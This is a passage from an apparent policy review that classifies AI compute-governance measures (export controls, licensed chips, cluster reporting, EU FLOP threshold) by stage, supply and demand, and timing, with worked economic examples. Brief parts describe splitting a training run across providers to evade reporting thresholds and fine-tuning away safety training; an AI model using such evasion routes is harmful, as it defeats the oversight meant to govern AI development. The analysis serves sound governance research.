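The grid shows that location checks and licensed chips share a target but need different work. Where a mechanism falls also depends on how one draws the columns. For example, the grid puts proof-of-learning under models and algorithms, while Ansari includes it among hardware-level mechanisms.

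The compute column does not cover chip plants or the machines inside them. Mapping the supply chain and assessing environmental impacts both fall under monitoring the wider industry, and the second is the closest match to the concerns in Texas. The grid also has no column for companies. Reuel and colleagues recognise that governments could regulate organisations' processes directly, but leave this out because the difficulties are mostly not technical. That is reasonable for a list of engineering problems, but someone who used the grid to classify laws would have nowhere to put a company's duty to vet its staff, and could not represent the dispute between model-based and company-based rules.

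### Hood's tools of government

In *The Tools of Government* (1983), the British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted policies by which of four government resources they use: information, which a government has because it sits at the centre of many networks; legal authority; money; and organisation, meaning the government's own staff, buildings and equipment. He called information "nodality" and money "treasure", so the initials spell NATO.

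Sorting four test measures this way gives a different result from the triad:

- **Export controls on AI chips** use authority, because the government forbids sales without a licence.
- **Subsidies for chip plants** use money.
- **Public compute for researchers** uses organisation where a public body runs the machines, as well as the money to buy them.
- **Cluster reporting** uses authority, because owners report only if the law makes them.

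The triad puts the first three together under allocation, while Hood's scheme separates them. Hood's scheme also groups cluster reporting with export controls, although reporting produces information and export controls restrict sales. By information, Hood means information that a government uses as a tool, for example by publishing a warning, and none of the twelve test measures relies mainly on that.

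## Classification by stage in the life of chips and models

Sorting by stage groups policies by where they apply as chips and models pass from one party to the next, whereas Hood's scheme sorts them by the resource a government uses. The stage affects who can be held responsible and what can be inspected, just as food inspectors find different people and things to check at a farm, a lorry or a restaurant kitchen. Sastry and colleagues describe one sequence of stages for chips and another for models. They call every step in a model's life a possible point of intervention, although they sort their own policy ideas by capacity.

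### Two sequences

Engineers design a chip, a plant manufactures it, a company sells it, and the buyer installs it in a data centre, often to rent it out through the cloud. The supply chain that Sastry and colleagues draw ends with the developers who use the chips. But a chip may later pass to a second owner, and eventually someone scraps it.

A model's life has four stages. In design, developers decide how many layers the network will have, which data it will learn from and how many times it will train on each item. Training usually takes most of the computation used to build the model. In enhancement, developers make the trained model more useful, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In deployment, people use the model, and each request triggers an inference.

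The table shows who controls each stage and what an outsider could see or refuse there. The figures come from Sastry and colleagues and from Ansari, and are listed with the years they apply to.

| Stage | Who acts | How concentrated | What others can observe | What someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chip designers | Nvidia over 90% of data-centre graphics processors (2021–23) | Published speed and memory | Approval of a design without a required control |
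| Fabrication | Chip plants and their suppliers | Three companies make the most advanced chips (2023) | Construction, electricity use | Machines, orders |
| Sale | Designers and exporters | Few sellers, many buyers | Customs records | An export licence |
| Data centre | Owners | About 140 sites above 100 megawatts (2023) | Buildings, heat, power draw | A permit or grid connection |
| Cloud rental | Compute providers | Three companies dominate outside China (2024) | Customers, chip-hours, network traffic | An account, or more chips |
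| Resale and retirement | Any owner | Hardly at all | Little without a registry | A re-export licence |
| Model design | Developers | Tens of organisations build the most advanced models (2024) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Training | Developers and data centres | As for model design | Long, steady use of many chips | Chips or approval |
| Enhancement | Anyone who has the model's weights | Hardly at all for published models | Little, because the jobs are small | Rented chips |
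| Deployment | Large services, or anyone who has the weights | A few big services, plus published models that run anywhere | Requests and accounts at a service | An account or a request |

A measure at an early stage has wide reach because supply is concentrated, so it matters how recent the figures are. Ansari's review of April 2026 relies on 2023 figures for manufacturing and cites two assessments of China's progress that are hard to reconcile. According to one, Chinese manufacturers are generations behind in lithography, the step that prints patterns onto a chip. According to the other, Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second is closer to the truth, an American law requiring Nvidia to add an off-switch to its chips would miss a growing share of the world's supply.

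Control over chips also becomes less concentrated at later stages of their life. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation, so a rule for chip plants needs the cooperation of a small number of managers, while a rule for used chips would need the cooperation of everyone who owns one.

Officials could see less at some stages than the table suggests. For example, a grid operator would notice the site of a very large training run but not a run like that of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. Training BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The Texas pause on grid connections starts at 75 megawatts, 500 times as much. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, as AI training.

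Monitoring cloud rental has a different weakness, because each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have hidden BLOOM's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Egan and Heim suggest that providers count each customer's chip-hours and trigger a warning when the total reaches some fraction of a legal threshold, which they could do without looking at the customer's data or code. This would catch a developer who ran all 58 jobs with one provider, but not one who spread them over ten.

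### Where the sequences meet

The life cycles of chips and models overlap in the data centre, where the same chips might train a model and later run it for users. The chips exist before the model does, but a trained model can be copied and run on other chips. If its developer publishes the weights or has them stolen, the developer cannot control where the copies run. Policies that work by controlling chips can therefore affect a model only while training or running it takes many chips.

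Most product rules focus on what companies sell and how people use it. Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate the development of AI as well as its deployment. They argue that regulating only deployment would be too late for the worst risks, because one copy of a model needs so few chips that officials could not find every copy. They add that the harm may depend little on the size or sensitivity of the deployment. For example, if a model helped one user design a new pathogen, the design could spread without the model spreading.

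An opponent could reply that rules on development also burden many projects that would never have hurt anyone. The size of that burden depends on how much computing a project must use before the rule applies, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing entirely.

### Where the twelve measures attach

A compute measure has a point of attachment, the stage at which it places its duty or device, and a point of effect, the stage at which it changes what happens. These can be different stages, just as a child-resistant cap is made in a factory but keeps children from opening the bottle at home.

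| Measure | Point of attachment | Main point of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Sale, resale | Training and deployment abroad |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Fabrication | Fabrication abroad |
| Subsidies for chip plants | Fabrication | Sale, once the plant produces chips |
| Public compute for researchers | Cloud rental, at a low price or none | Training and enhancement |
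| EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Training, deployment | Deployment |
| Cluster reporting | Data centre | Training, by showing who could do it |
| Texas pause on grid connections | Data centre | Data centre |
| Identity checks and limits on remote access | Sale, cloud rental | Training and deployment |
| Location verification | Sale, data centre | Resale |
| International chip registry | Fabrication, sale, resale and retirement | Resale |
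| Compute reserve | Sale, cloud rental | Training and deployment |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Chip design, data centre | Training and deployment |

Controls on chipmaking equipment appear under fabrication because the life of a chip has no earlier stage that covers the machines used to make it. Location checks do not appear under chip design because the H100 already contains hardware that could sign the replies. The EU threshold applies at two stages because a developer must notify the Commission about the training run and later report serious incidents, which mostly happen once people use the model.

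Sale has the most measures, with five, followed by the data centre with four. Chip design has one. Training and deployment share one, the EU threshold, and no measures apply to model design or enhancement.

Eleven of the twelve policies apply only at stages in a chip's life. Seven of the twelve have their effect in a model's life, but of those only the EU threshold also applies there. Governments regulate chips because they can count and withhold them, but such rules are imprecise. A Chinese hospital that wants to train a model to read scans needs the same chips as a weapons laboratory, and a rule applied at the point of sale can distinguish the two only by relying on what the buyer says.

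The table has fewer measures for training than the literature does. Proof-of-learning and approval by several parties would both apply at that stage, but neither is among the twelve measures. The lack of measures for model design is easier to justify, since developers use little compute before a run starts and officials have nothing to withhold. The one American attempt to reach that stage, Executive Order 14110, required companies to report training runs they were planning as well as those under way.

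Enhancement is a more worrying gap. Ansari cites an estimate by Pistillo and Villalobos that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training, which in their view makes it impractical to track. For a model at the EU threshold, 1 per cent is 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand chips would finish in about three days at the usual round figures. Reinforcement learning on recent reasoning models can take far more computation, so a developer's enhancement of its own model may be visible when an outsider's is not. An outsider's enhancement can still matter, since fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, as Qi and colleagues showed according to *Beyond Training*.

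### One licensed chip at three stages

Petrie's design for a chip that needs a licence shows that a policy can take effect long after the stage it attaches to. At the design stage, engineers add security blocks that check each licence. Each block has a random number generator, so that an owner cannot reuse an old licence, and the factory writes the public key permanently into memory. The buyer notices nothing while the chip is being made and sold.

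The second stage is the data centre, perhaps years later. Take the training run from the first section, with 20,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, and suppose each licence allows 10^21 FLOP. Each chip performs

10^15 FLOP/s × 7,776,000 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

and so needs four licences. The authority would have to issue 80,000 for this one run, presumably by machine. Each licence lasts about 29 days.

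The effect occurs during the training run. If the authority withheld the third licence, the run would stop after about 58 days. In RAND's version, the chips would instead slow to 1 per cent of their speed, and the remaining 32 days of work would take almost nine years.

A different party acts at each stage. The chip designer adds the circuits, the data-centre operator requests the licences, and the developer whose training run stops may be a customer who only rents the chips. The law's drafters would have to bind the designer and the operator and decide what the developer is owed. A lawyer for the designer would therefore have good reason to classify the measure under design, while an official worried about dangerous models could just as reasonably put it under training.

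Point of attachment is easier to agree on than point of effect, because the text of a rule usually names the person with the duty, whereas its effect has to be predicted. Two officials might well disagree about whether American export controls mainly hold back training in China or speed up the design of Chinese chips. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict controls speed up Chinese chip design.

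### Resale and retirement

Licensing also solves the problem of keeping control of a chip when it changes owners, although the table does not list it under that problem. The second owner needs licences just as the first did, whereas most other measures become less effective after the transfer.

American export controls cover re-export, so a company in Malaysia needs permission to send a restricted chip on to China. This rule is hard to enforce. Ansari points out that border guards can detect smuggled uranium because it is radioactive, whereas chips emit no radiation. Trade statistics are one substitute for detection at the border. Ramli used customs data to find intermediary countries through which chips seemed to flow around the controls. Such data can reveal a route, but tracking a particular chip requires location checks and a registry.

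Even fewer policies cover the retirement of chips. Only the registry does, by recording when an owner destroys a chip. An owner who wanted to hide a chip could falsely report it as scrapped, so an inspector would have to see the remains. Some designs for tamper-proof chips include tiny fuses that blow and permanently disable the chip if someone breaks in. In principle, an owner could blow the fuses on purpose and use the chip's failure to respond as proof that it no longer works, but an unplugged chip would also fail to respond.

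How much this matters depends on what data centres do with old chips. About 750 H100s reach the limit that the American rule on remote access sets for Chinese-owned customers, so an operator that replaced 20,000 of them would discard enough for 26 clusters of that size. The second owner would pay more for electricity per calculation than someone with new chips, which may put off commercial buyers but not a government that cannot get better chips. Ansari does not estimate how many AI chips people resell, so it is hard to say whether the gap is large.

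### Inference

Deployment accounts for most of the world's AI computing but only one test measure. Google, for example, estimated that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021. At the usual round figures, a company that ran 20,000 chips for a year to answer users' requests would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 25 times the EU threshold, but none of it counts because the threshold covers only training. *Beyond Training* finds no duty that depends on inference compute in the EU's regime, the revoked American order or Britain's voluntary arrangements.

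This mattered less while training largely fixed what a model could do. Now developers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by running it many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that uses more computing power at inference. The first would be far above the EU threshold and the second well below it. Developers can also give a modest model tools and a memory so that it works as an agent, or compress a strong model until it runs on a home computer.

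Every category in Ansari's April review of hardware mechanisms had enough entries. In a separate discussion of training and inference, Ansari noted that most of these mechanisms were meant for training, and that researchers had "not yet produced a comprehensive framework for inference-time compute governance". Ansari proposed one five months later in *Beyond Training*.

The new scheme keeps the three functions and again has twenty mechanisms. Ansari took them from academic papers and from the documentation of companies that sell access to models, as it stood on 22 May 2026. Ansari searched the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock by keyword rather than reading them in full. Coverage of Bedrock was the thinnest. Ansari excluded two candidates because each had at most one academic source and no company offered them.

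| Function | Working technology on sale | Near-term | Requires R&D | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (6) | Counting the tokens (pieces of text) in each request; counting hidden reasoning; recording the region that served a request; identifying the customer | Classifying requests by which parts of the model they activate | | Measuring the energy of each request |
| Verification (7) | Signed records of an agent's actions; reports of capability tests; logs of sources; visible reasoning | Proof that a model ran in a sealed part of the chip | Mathematical proof of each inference; a certificate for each output | |
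| Enforcement (7) | Access tiers; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated environments for their tools; suspension | | | |

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms are in the first column, compared with a minority in April. The difference is partly real, since companies meter requests and suspend accounts every day for business reasons, but it also comes partly from the scale. *Beyond Training* describes its scale as identical to the earlier one, but in April a mechanism counted as deployable if a working prototype or system existed, and in September it counts if a major provider sells the underlying technology. Reports of capability tests get the top rating although each company writes its own and nobody outside confirms them. Proving the results independently would require research. Measuring the energy a request uses is rated "speculative", at the other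 end of the scale, even though data centres already have power meters.

Unlike the April review, this one had a second rater, who independently rated seven of the mechanisms. The two raters agreed exactly on five and were one step apart on the other two. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74, and unweighted kappa was 0.53. With only seven cases, one changed rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13. The check is therefore weak, and it did not cover the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against opponents.

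Ansari rates the mechanisms against four possible opponents, each at three levels of strength: the developer of a model, the company that deploys it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Against a weak user, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate. Against a state that runs the model on its own machines, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate, because such a state doesn't go through the company whose filters and meters the scheme relies on. Anyone who downloads a published model and runs it at home avoids these controls in the same way, and the companies' documentation doesn't cover such users.

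Monitoring inference also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring training, because it may reveal what individuals ask, such as a patient's questions about an illness, rather than information about a company. *Beyond Training* compares it to the surveillance of communications, which is much more sensitive than financial reporting. However, deployment may be the only stage most governments can influence. Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish a "Compute North", whose countries host the data centres that can train advanced models, from a "Compute South", whose influence is mostly limited to how people deploy them.

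Sorting the mechanisms by function could not have revealed the gap in the coverage of inference on its own, because Ansari's three functional categories were full in April. The gap appeared only when Ansari asked which part of a model's life the entries applied to. Ansari made this observation in the discussion, without systematically sorting the mechanisms by stage. Hooker had already criticised compute thresholds for leaving out inference, and Pistillo and Villalobos had listed it among the ways to get round them. They were considering how models gain abilities, which required no classification.

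Classifying policies by function then had a different use, which was to suggest what might fill the empty stage. *Beyond Training* compares its twenty mechanisms with the hardware ones and finds counterparts for twelve. Nine apply much the same control at a different stage, such as suspending a user's access instead of switching off a chip. Three depend on the hardware version. For example, a company's promise to run a model only in Europe is more credible if someone can verify where its chips are. The other eight have no close substitute in hardware, and several of them stretch the idea of a compute policy, because measures such as filtering a model's answers or logging its sources would work the same way if computing were free.

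## Supply-side and demand-side measures

Writers on policy use "supply-side" and "demand-side" in at least three ways, and some measures are supply-side in one sense and demand-side in another. The distinction seems natural for compute measures because most of them change either the number of chips in the world or the number of people who want them, whereas filtering a model's answers changes neither.

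### Three meanings

In the chip market, a supply-side measure acts on the companies that make and sell chips, and a demand-side measure acts on the people who buy and use them. American export controls are supply-side because the exporter needs the licence. A voucher that helped a start-up rent chips would be demand-side.

Writers on nuclear weapons use these terms differently. For them, supply-side measures keep a technology from a state, and demand-side measures reduce the state's desire for it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cites an estimate that about 30 countries already had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. Withholding technology does little to stop such countries, so Sagan urged policymakers to pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

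He examined three explanations: fear of an enemy, the interests of politicians and bureaucracies at home, and the wish to look modern. South Africa fits the first, since it built six weapons in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991, when it no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack. But a policy that weakens one motive can strengthen another. An American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons makes the ally less afraid, but it also weakens the norm against relying on such weapons. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a later comparison of several cases, defends the older view that security concerns underlie the domestic politics and the norms too.

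The motives apply fairly well to chips. A government may want its own AI chips because it fears that another country will cut off its supply, because local companies are lobbying for subsidies, or because a national supercomputer brings prestige. A credible promise of access to foreign chips would ease the fear without affecting the lobbying or the prestige.

National planners need to know how much compute their country has and whether its people can use it. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), written for the organisation's mostly rich members, divides a national plan into capacity (availability and use), effectiveness (people, policy, innovation and access) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). Capacity roughly corresponds to supply and effectiveness to demand, although the OECD counts use under capacity.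 A country that buys a supercomputer but trains nobody to program it has improved only its capacity. The OECD found that no country at the time had enough data on its AI compute or a targeted plan for it.

Some measures can be classed as supply-side or demand-side depending on whether the classification refers to chips or to compute. When Britain bought the chips for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer for researchers, it added to demand for chips and to the country's supply of compute. The Texas pause on grid connections holds back demand for chips, because a company without electricity has little use for them, but it also limits the supply of working data centres. Both measures have two effects because they act on data centres, which buy chips and provide computing power. Anyone who calls such a measure "supply-side" therefore needs to specify which supply they mean.

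### A table from climate policy

Climate researchers classify policies by whether they target supply or demand and by whether they restrict something or support it. For decades, governments mainly tried to reduce demand for fossil fuels, for example by taxing carbon. *Supply-side climate policy* (Lazarus, Erickson and Tempest, 2015) argued that governments should also consider limiting extraction, by ending subsidies to producers or paying owners to leave fuel in the ground. Fergus Green and Richard Denniss later put the options in a table with four cells, described in Digital Journal's *New study makes the case for supply-side climate change policies*. A production quota restricts the supply of fossil fuels, and a carbon price restricts demand for them. A subsidy for renewable energy supports the supply of alternatives, and a subsidy for buying efficient appliances supports demand for them.

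The next table sorts the test measures in the same way, using the chip market as the market in question.

| | Supply: those who make and sell chips | Demand: those who buy and use chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrictive** | Export controls on AI chips; controls on chipmaking equipment; limits on remote access | Texas pause, by effect; chips that need a licence to run; EU threshold, weakly |
| **Supportive** | Subsidies for chip plants; compute reserve, when it sells | Public compute for researchers; compute reserve, when it buys |

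Cluster reporting, location verification, the chip registry and identity checks on cloud customers do not fit in any cell of the table, because they give officials information without directly making chips scarcer or more plentiful. The climate table has no cell for monitoring either.

The compute reserve appears twice, and the category it is given while it is buying is misleading. Sastry and colleagues expect the purchases to raise demand and prices, and to maintain the incentive to build chip plants. The reserve therefore supports chipmakers but restricts the companies it outbids, and that restriction is the purpose if the agency wants to slow AI down.

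A deeper difference between the tables is that all four cells in the climate table serve the same goal, because the supportive policies help alternatives to fossil fuels. In the compute table, a subsidy for chip plants supports what export controls restrict. A table that matched the climate one exactly would reserve the supportive cells for safer alternatives to whatever the restrictions are meant to prevent. One candidate is subsidised inference for defensive uses of AI, which Sastry and colleagues suggest.

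Green and Denniss complained that climate policy experts nearly always left out measures that restrict supply. In compute policy, these are the best-known measures. One of their arguments for restricting supply helps explain why. They argued that a few producers are easier to supervise than many users, which is at least as true of chips as of coal.

### Measures that restrict demand

The opposite cell, restrictive demand-side measures, seems to be the neglected one in compute policy. It has three entries, but none was meant to reduce demand for compute. Texas officials were worried about electricity and water. The EU threshold gives developers a reason to stay below 10^25 FLOP, but no reason to use less compute if their model is far below the threshold or already above it. Licensed chips would limit what owners can do with chips they have already bought.

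The cell has no counterpart to the carbon tax, which would be a charge on each chip or each unit of computation. The closest measure in force is the 25 per cent fee on H200 sales to China, which applies alongside a limit on how many units exporters may ship there. A fee and a limit can have the same effect one year and quite different effects the next, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that many companies make identical chips at a cost of $20,000 each, and that buyers' demand follows

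P = 60 − 2Q

where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is the number of chips sold in a year, in millions. Without any policy, competition pushes the price down to cost, and companies sell 20 million chips. A quota of 15 million raises the price to 60 − 2 × 15 = 30, or $30,000. So does a tax of $10,000 a chip, and at that price buyers again want 15 million. Either way, buyers pay $10,000 above cost for each of 15 million chips, a total of $150 billion. Under the quota this money goes to whoever holds the permits to produce, and under the tax it goes to the treasury. A government that auctioned the permits could collect it too.

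Now suppose AI becomes more useful and demand rises to P = 80 − 2Q, while the quota and the tax stay the same.

| | Chips sold | Price | Paid above cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, quota | 15 million | $30,000 | $150 billion |
| First year, tax | 15 million | $30,000 | $150 billion |
| After demand rises, quota | 15 million | $50,000 | $450 billion |
| After demand rises, tax | 25 million | $30,000 | $250 billion |

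The quota fixes the quantity and lets the price move, and the tax does the reverse. For someone who wants to slow AI down, a drawback of the tax is that it allowed 10 million more chips just when companies most wanted them.

The example also shows a weakness in the labels. If the government taxes buyers, they pay $20,000 to the chipmaker and $10,000 to the treasury. If it taxes chipmakers, they charge buyers $30,000 and pay $10,000 of it to the treasury. Buyers pay the same total and buy the same number of chips in both cases, although the first tax is demand-side and the second is supply-side. The choice does matter for collection, since there are far fewer chipmakers than buyers, and for exports, which a tax on American chip companies could cover but a tax on American buyers would not.

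### Choosing between a quota and a tax

The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) whether a regulator should set prices or quantities when costs are uncertain. His answer depends on how fast the harm grows with quantity, compared with how fast the product's value to its users falls.

In the invented market, suppose that one more chip does $10,000 of harm to the public when sales are 15 million, so that the quota and the tax were both exactly right in the first year. For every further million chips, let the harm of one more chip grow by s thousand dollars. After demand rises, the best quantity is the one at which the last buyer's valuation equals the cost of the chip plus the harm:

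80 − 2Q = 20 + 10 + s(Q − 15), so Q = 15 + 20 ÷ (2 + s)

If s is 0, the best quantity is 25 million. The tax achieves it, and the quota falls 10 million short. If s is 6, the best quantity is 17.5 million. The quantity under the quota is then 2.5 million too low, which costs society $25 billion, and the quantity under the tax is 7.5 million too high, which costs $225 billion. The two instruments do equally badly when s equals the slope of the demand curve, which is 2.

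How much risk each additional chip adds as the total grows is guesswork. Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous quite suddenly beyond a certain amount of compute should prefer a quota, and someone who thinks that each additional chip adds a little risk should prefer a tax. Both would have to assume that the risk depends on the total number of chips, which is doubtful, because a quota of 15 million chips wouldn't stop one rich developer from buying 100,000 of them for a single training run.

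Sastry and colleagues similarly object that a production quota wouldn't help a government choose who gets chips, except by pricing some buyers out. A uniform tax has the same problem. In the first year of the example, the buyers who drop out are those who value a chip at between $20,000 and $30,000, and they are more likely to include universities than large AI companies. Sastry and colleagues also worry about buyers who already struggle to afford compute. A government could help them with money from a tax or auctioned permits.

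They also object that a quota would discourage investment in chip plants, which take years and many billions of dollars to build, so a government that changed its mind couldn't quickly get more chips. Under a tax, chipmakers in the example would still have a reason to expand from 15 million chips to 25 million.

Sastry and colleagues' remaining objection is that a quota could cut chipmakers' profits and so turn powerful companies against it. In the invented market, chipmakers instead gain $150 billion if the government gives them the permits for free. Sastry and colleagues accept that limits on output can benefit producers, but consider this unlikely for AI chips, where a few firms already have a lot of power over prices.

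Giving the invented market a single seller shows why. With the original demand, that company would earn the most by selling 10 million chips at $40,000 each, for a profit of 10 million × ($40,000 − $20,000) = $200 billion. A quota of 15 million would not affect it, and a quota of 8 million would reduce its profit to $192 billion. The $10,000 tax would cut its sales to 7.5 million. The real chip market is somewhere between these two cases, so a quota of 15 million and a tax of $10,000 probably wouldn't match so neatly in practice.

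### Existing plants and other countries

Timing is one argument for restricting supply, which Green and Denniss make about coal mines and pipelines. Once an owner has paid for a plant, it makes sense to run it as long as the price covers the running costs. Suppose that $15,000 of the $20,000 cost of a chip pays for the plant, and that chipmakers have already built enough plants for 20 million chips a year. A tax of $10,000 would leave them $10,000 a chip, twice their running costs of $5,000, so they would keep making 20 million a year. The tax would reduce output only as they put off replacing old plants. An early limit on new plants would avoid this problem.

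An expected restriction can do harm before it takes effect. Green and Denniss warn that fossil fuel companies may extract faster if they expect stricter rules. Chip buyers would have a similar reason to stock up before a tax or an export ban.

Restricting demand in only some countries has another drawback. Asheim and Harstad's *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand* shows that demand-side policies alone lower the world price of fossil fuels, which increases what a country gains by abandoning a climate treaty. The same can happen with chips. If the invented market is split into two equal blocs, each with demand P = 60 − 4Q, and output stays at 20 million chips, each bloc buys 10 million at $20,000. If one bloc then taxes its buyers $10,000 a chip, the price before tax falls to $15,000. The taxing bloc buys 8.75 million chips and the other buys 11.25 million, so the tax moves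 1.25 million chips abroad without reducing the total.

A production quota, by contrast, raises the world price and so rewards any country outside the agreement that can make chips. Asheim and Harstad conclude that a climate treaty needs a balance of supply-side and demand-side measures to keep countries in it. A treaty on compute would probably need both too, at least if countries outside it could make advanced chips.

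### Export controls and the wish for domestic chips

Chip exports also affect demand in Sagan's sense, the wish to have a technology. Among the side effects of export controls, Sastry and colleagues list a stronger incentive for targeted countries to develop their own semiconductors. The game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues gives a similar result. Both conclusions rest on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of what Chinese companies bought.

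Events in 2026 are harder to interpret. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports are a restrictive demand-side measure, and a list of test measures drawn up in China might well have included an example in that cell. The restrictions may show that the Chinese government now wants domestic chips more than American ones. But Chinese customers were still buying licensed Nvidia chips in the autumn, and a government has little need to restrict imports that its companies don't want. The export controls could have changed the government's preferences more than the companies'.

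The goal of a demand-side policy is also unclear. Nuclear diplomats want other states to stop wanting the bomb. The US has no similar hope that China will stop wanting AI, and might prefer Chinese companies to keep wanting American chips, since their dependence gives Washington influence. A reliable supply would encourage that dependence but also increase what China could build. Sagan saw the same difficulty in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promotes civilian reactors in exchange for inspections and so increases the number of states with the means to make a weapon. In any case, the US can hardly promise a reliable supply while Congress is considering tighter controls.

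## Measures before and after the event

The timing of a measure also matters, because chip buyers who expect tighter rules can stock up before the rules take effect. Lawyers and economists call a measure *ex ante* if it comes before some event and *ex post* if it comes after. The labels have meaning only in relation to a particular event. A driving test, for example, is *ex post* relative to the lessons but *ex ante* relative to the first drive alone.

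An economist who studies accidents usually classifies measures by whether they come before or after the harm, while a customs officer is more likely to use the sale as the reference point. If a check takes place after the sale but before any harm, the economist could correctly call it ex ante and the customs officer ex post.

### One batch of chips

Suppose a compute provider buys 20,000 AI chips on 10 January and finishes connecting them into one cluster on 1 June. On 1 July a developer rents the cluster for a 90-day training run, which starts on 1 September. By the usual round figures, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 September and ends in late November at about 6.2 × 10^25. The developer releases the model on 1 March, and that summer someone uses it to cause serious harm.

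Four measures affect this batch. The chips first report their location when the provider switches them on in February. The provider checks the developer's identity on 1 July, before signing the contract. The developer must notify the European Commission by 15 July. If each chip needs a licence for every 10^21 FLOP, the first licences run out on 29 September.

| Event | First location check (February) | Customer check (1 July) | EU notice (due 15 July) | First licence expires (29 September) |
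|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, 10 January | After | After | After | After |
| Cluster complete, 1 June | Before | After | After | After |
| Training starts, 1 September | Before | Before | Before | After |
| Run passes 10^25 FLOP, 15 September | Before | Before | Before | After |
| Release, 1 March | Before | Before | Before | Before |
| Harm, summer | Before | Before | Before | Before |

All four measures are ex post if the event is the sale and ex ante if it is the harm. Choosing the harm would make nearly all twelve test measures ex ante, because only the EU threshold imposes a duty triggered by harm, the duty to report serious incidents.

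Some of these dates depend on the size of the allowance in each licence. The first 20,000 licences together allow 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. For them to expire before the training run reached 10^25 FLOP, an authority would have to allow each chip less than 5 × 10^20 FLOP. For a cluster of 50,000 chips the limit would be 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so an allowance that is small enough for one cluster can be too large for a bigger one.

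The timing of customer checks can also change. The American rule of November 2026 makes exporters keep records of a data centre's identity checks, so part of the checking happens earlier, at the sale. The table shows only the first location check, but later ones might continue for years, before and after almost every event.

### The EU's duty to notify

The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start well before a model reaches 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online text of the rule, a developer must notify without delay, and within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The developer in the example can work out on 1 July that 20,000 chips will pass the threshold within 90 days, so its notice is due by 15 July, almost seven weeks before training starts.

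The act gives a reason in one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. Training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

Without the clause about knowledge, the notice would be due on 29 September, two weeks after the run passed the threshold. The cluster performs another 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP in those two weeks, so a developer that planned a run of just under 2 × 10^25 could finish before it had to tell anyone. The clause prevents that, provided the Commission can show what the developer knew and when, but a developer could claim that it had meant to stop at 9 × 10^24 and changed its mind.

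The same threshold triggers other duties tied to other events. The law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, before they first place it on the market. The tests are therefore due by 1 March, while serious incidents are reported only after they happen.

The release also affects whether the duties apply. The act covers only models on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. A notice due in July concerns a model that may not go on sale until March, if at all. A developer with no plans to sell in Europe might reasonably argue in July that it had no duties to the Commission.

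### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to control dangerous activities: safety regulation, which sets rules before harm occurs, and liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards, usually through a lawsuit. His paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) argued that the choice depends on four things: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law broadly followed this logic, with lawsuits controlling ordinary accidents and regulation controlling many hazards to health and the environment.

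Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts most of this into mathematics. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off when the total cost is as small as possible:

x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only lawsuits instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the company's assets. It spends too little on care if q is below 1 or if y is smaller than h. The regulator has a different problem. It can't see each company's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average company, which is too strict for the safe ones and too lax for the dangerous ones.

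An invented example shows how much the two problems can matter. Two developers could each run extra safety tests that cost $50 million and cut the chance of a serious accident from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. An accident would do $100 billion of harm with developer A's model and $10 billion with developer B's. The tests are worth 0.002 × $100 billion = $200 million in A's case and $20 million in B's, so only A should run them.

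| Arrangement | A tests? | B tests? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Yes | No | $150 million |
| Rule that binds both | Yes | Yes | $120 million |
| Liability, assets of $40 billion, certain lawsuit | Yes | No | $150 million |
| Liability, assets of $10 billion, certain lawsuit | No | No | None |
| Liability, assets of $40 billion, lawsuit half the time | No | No | None |

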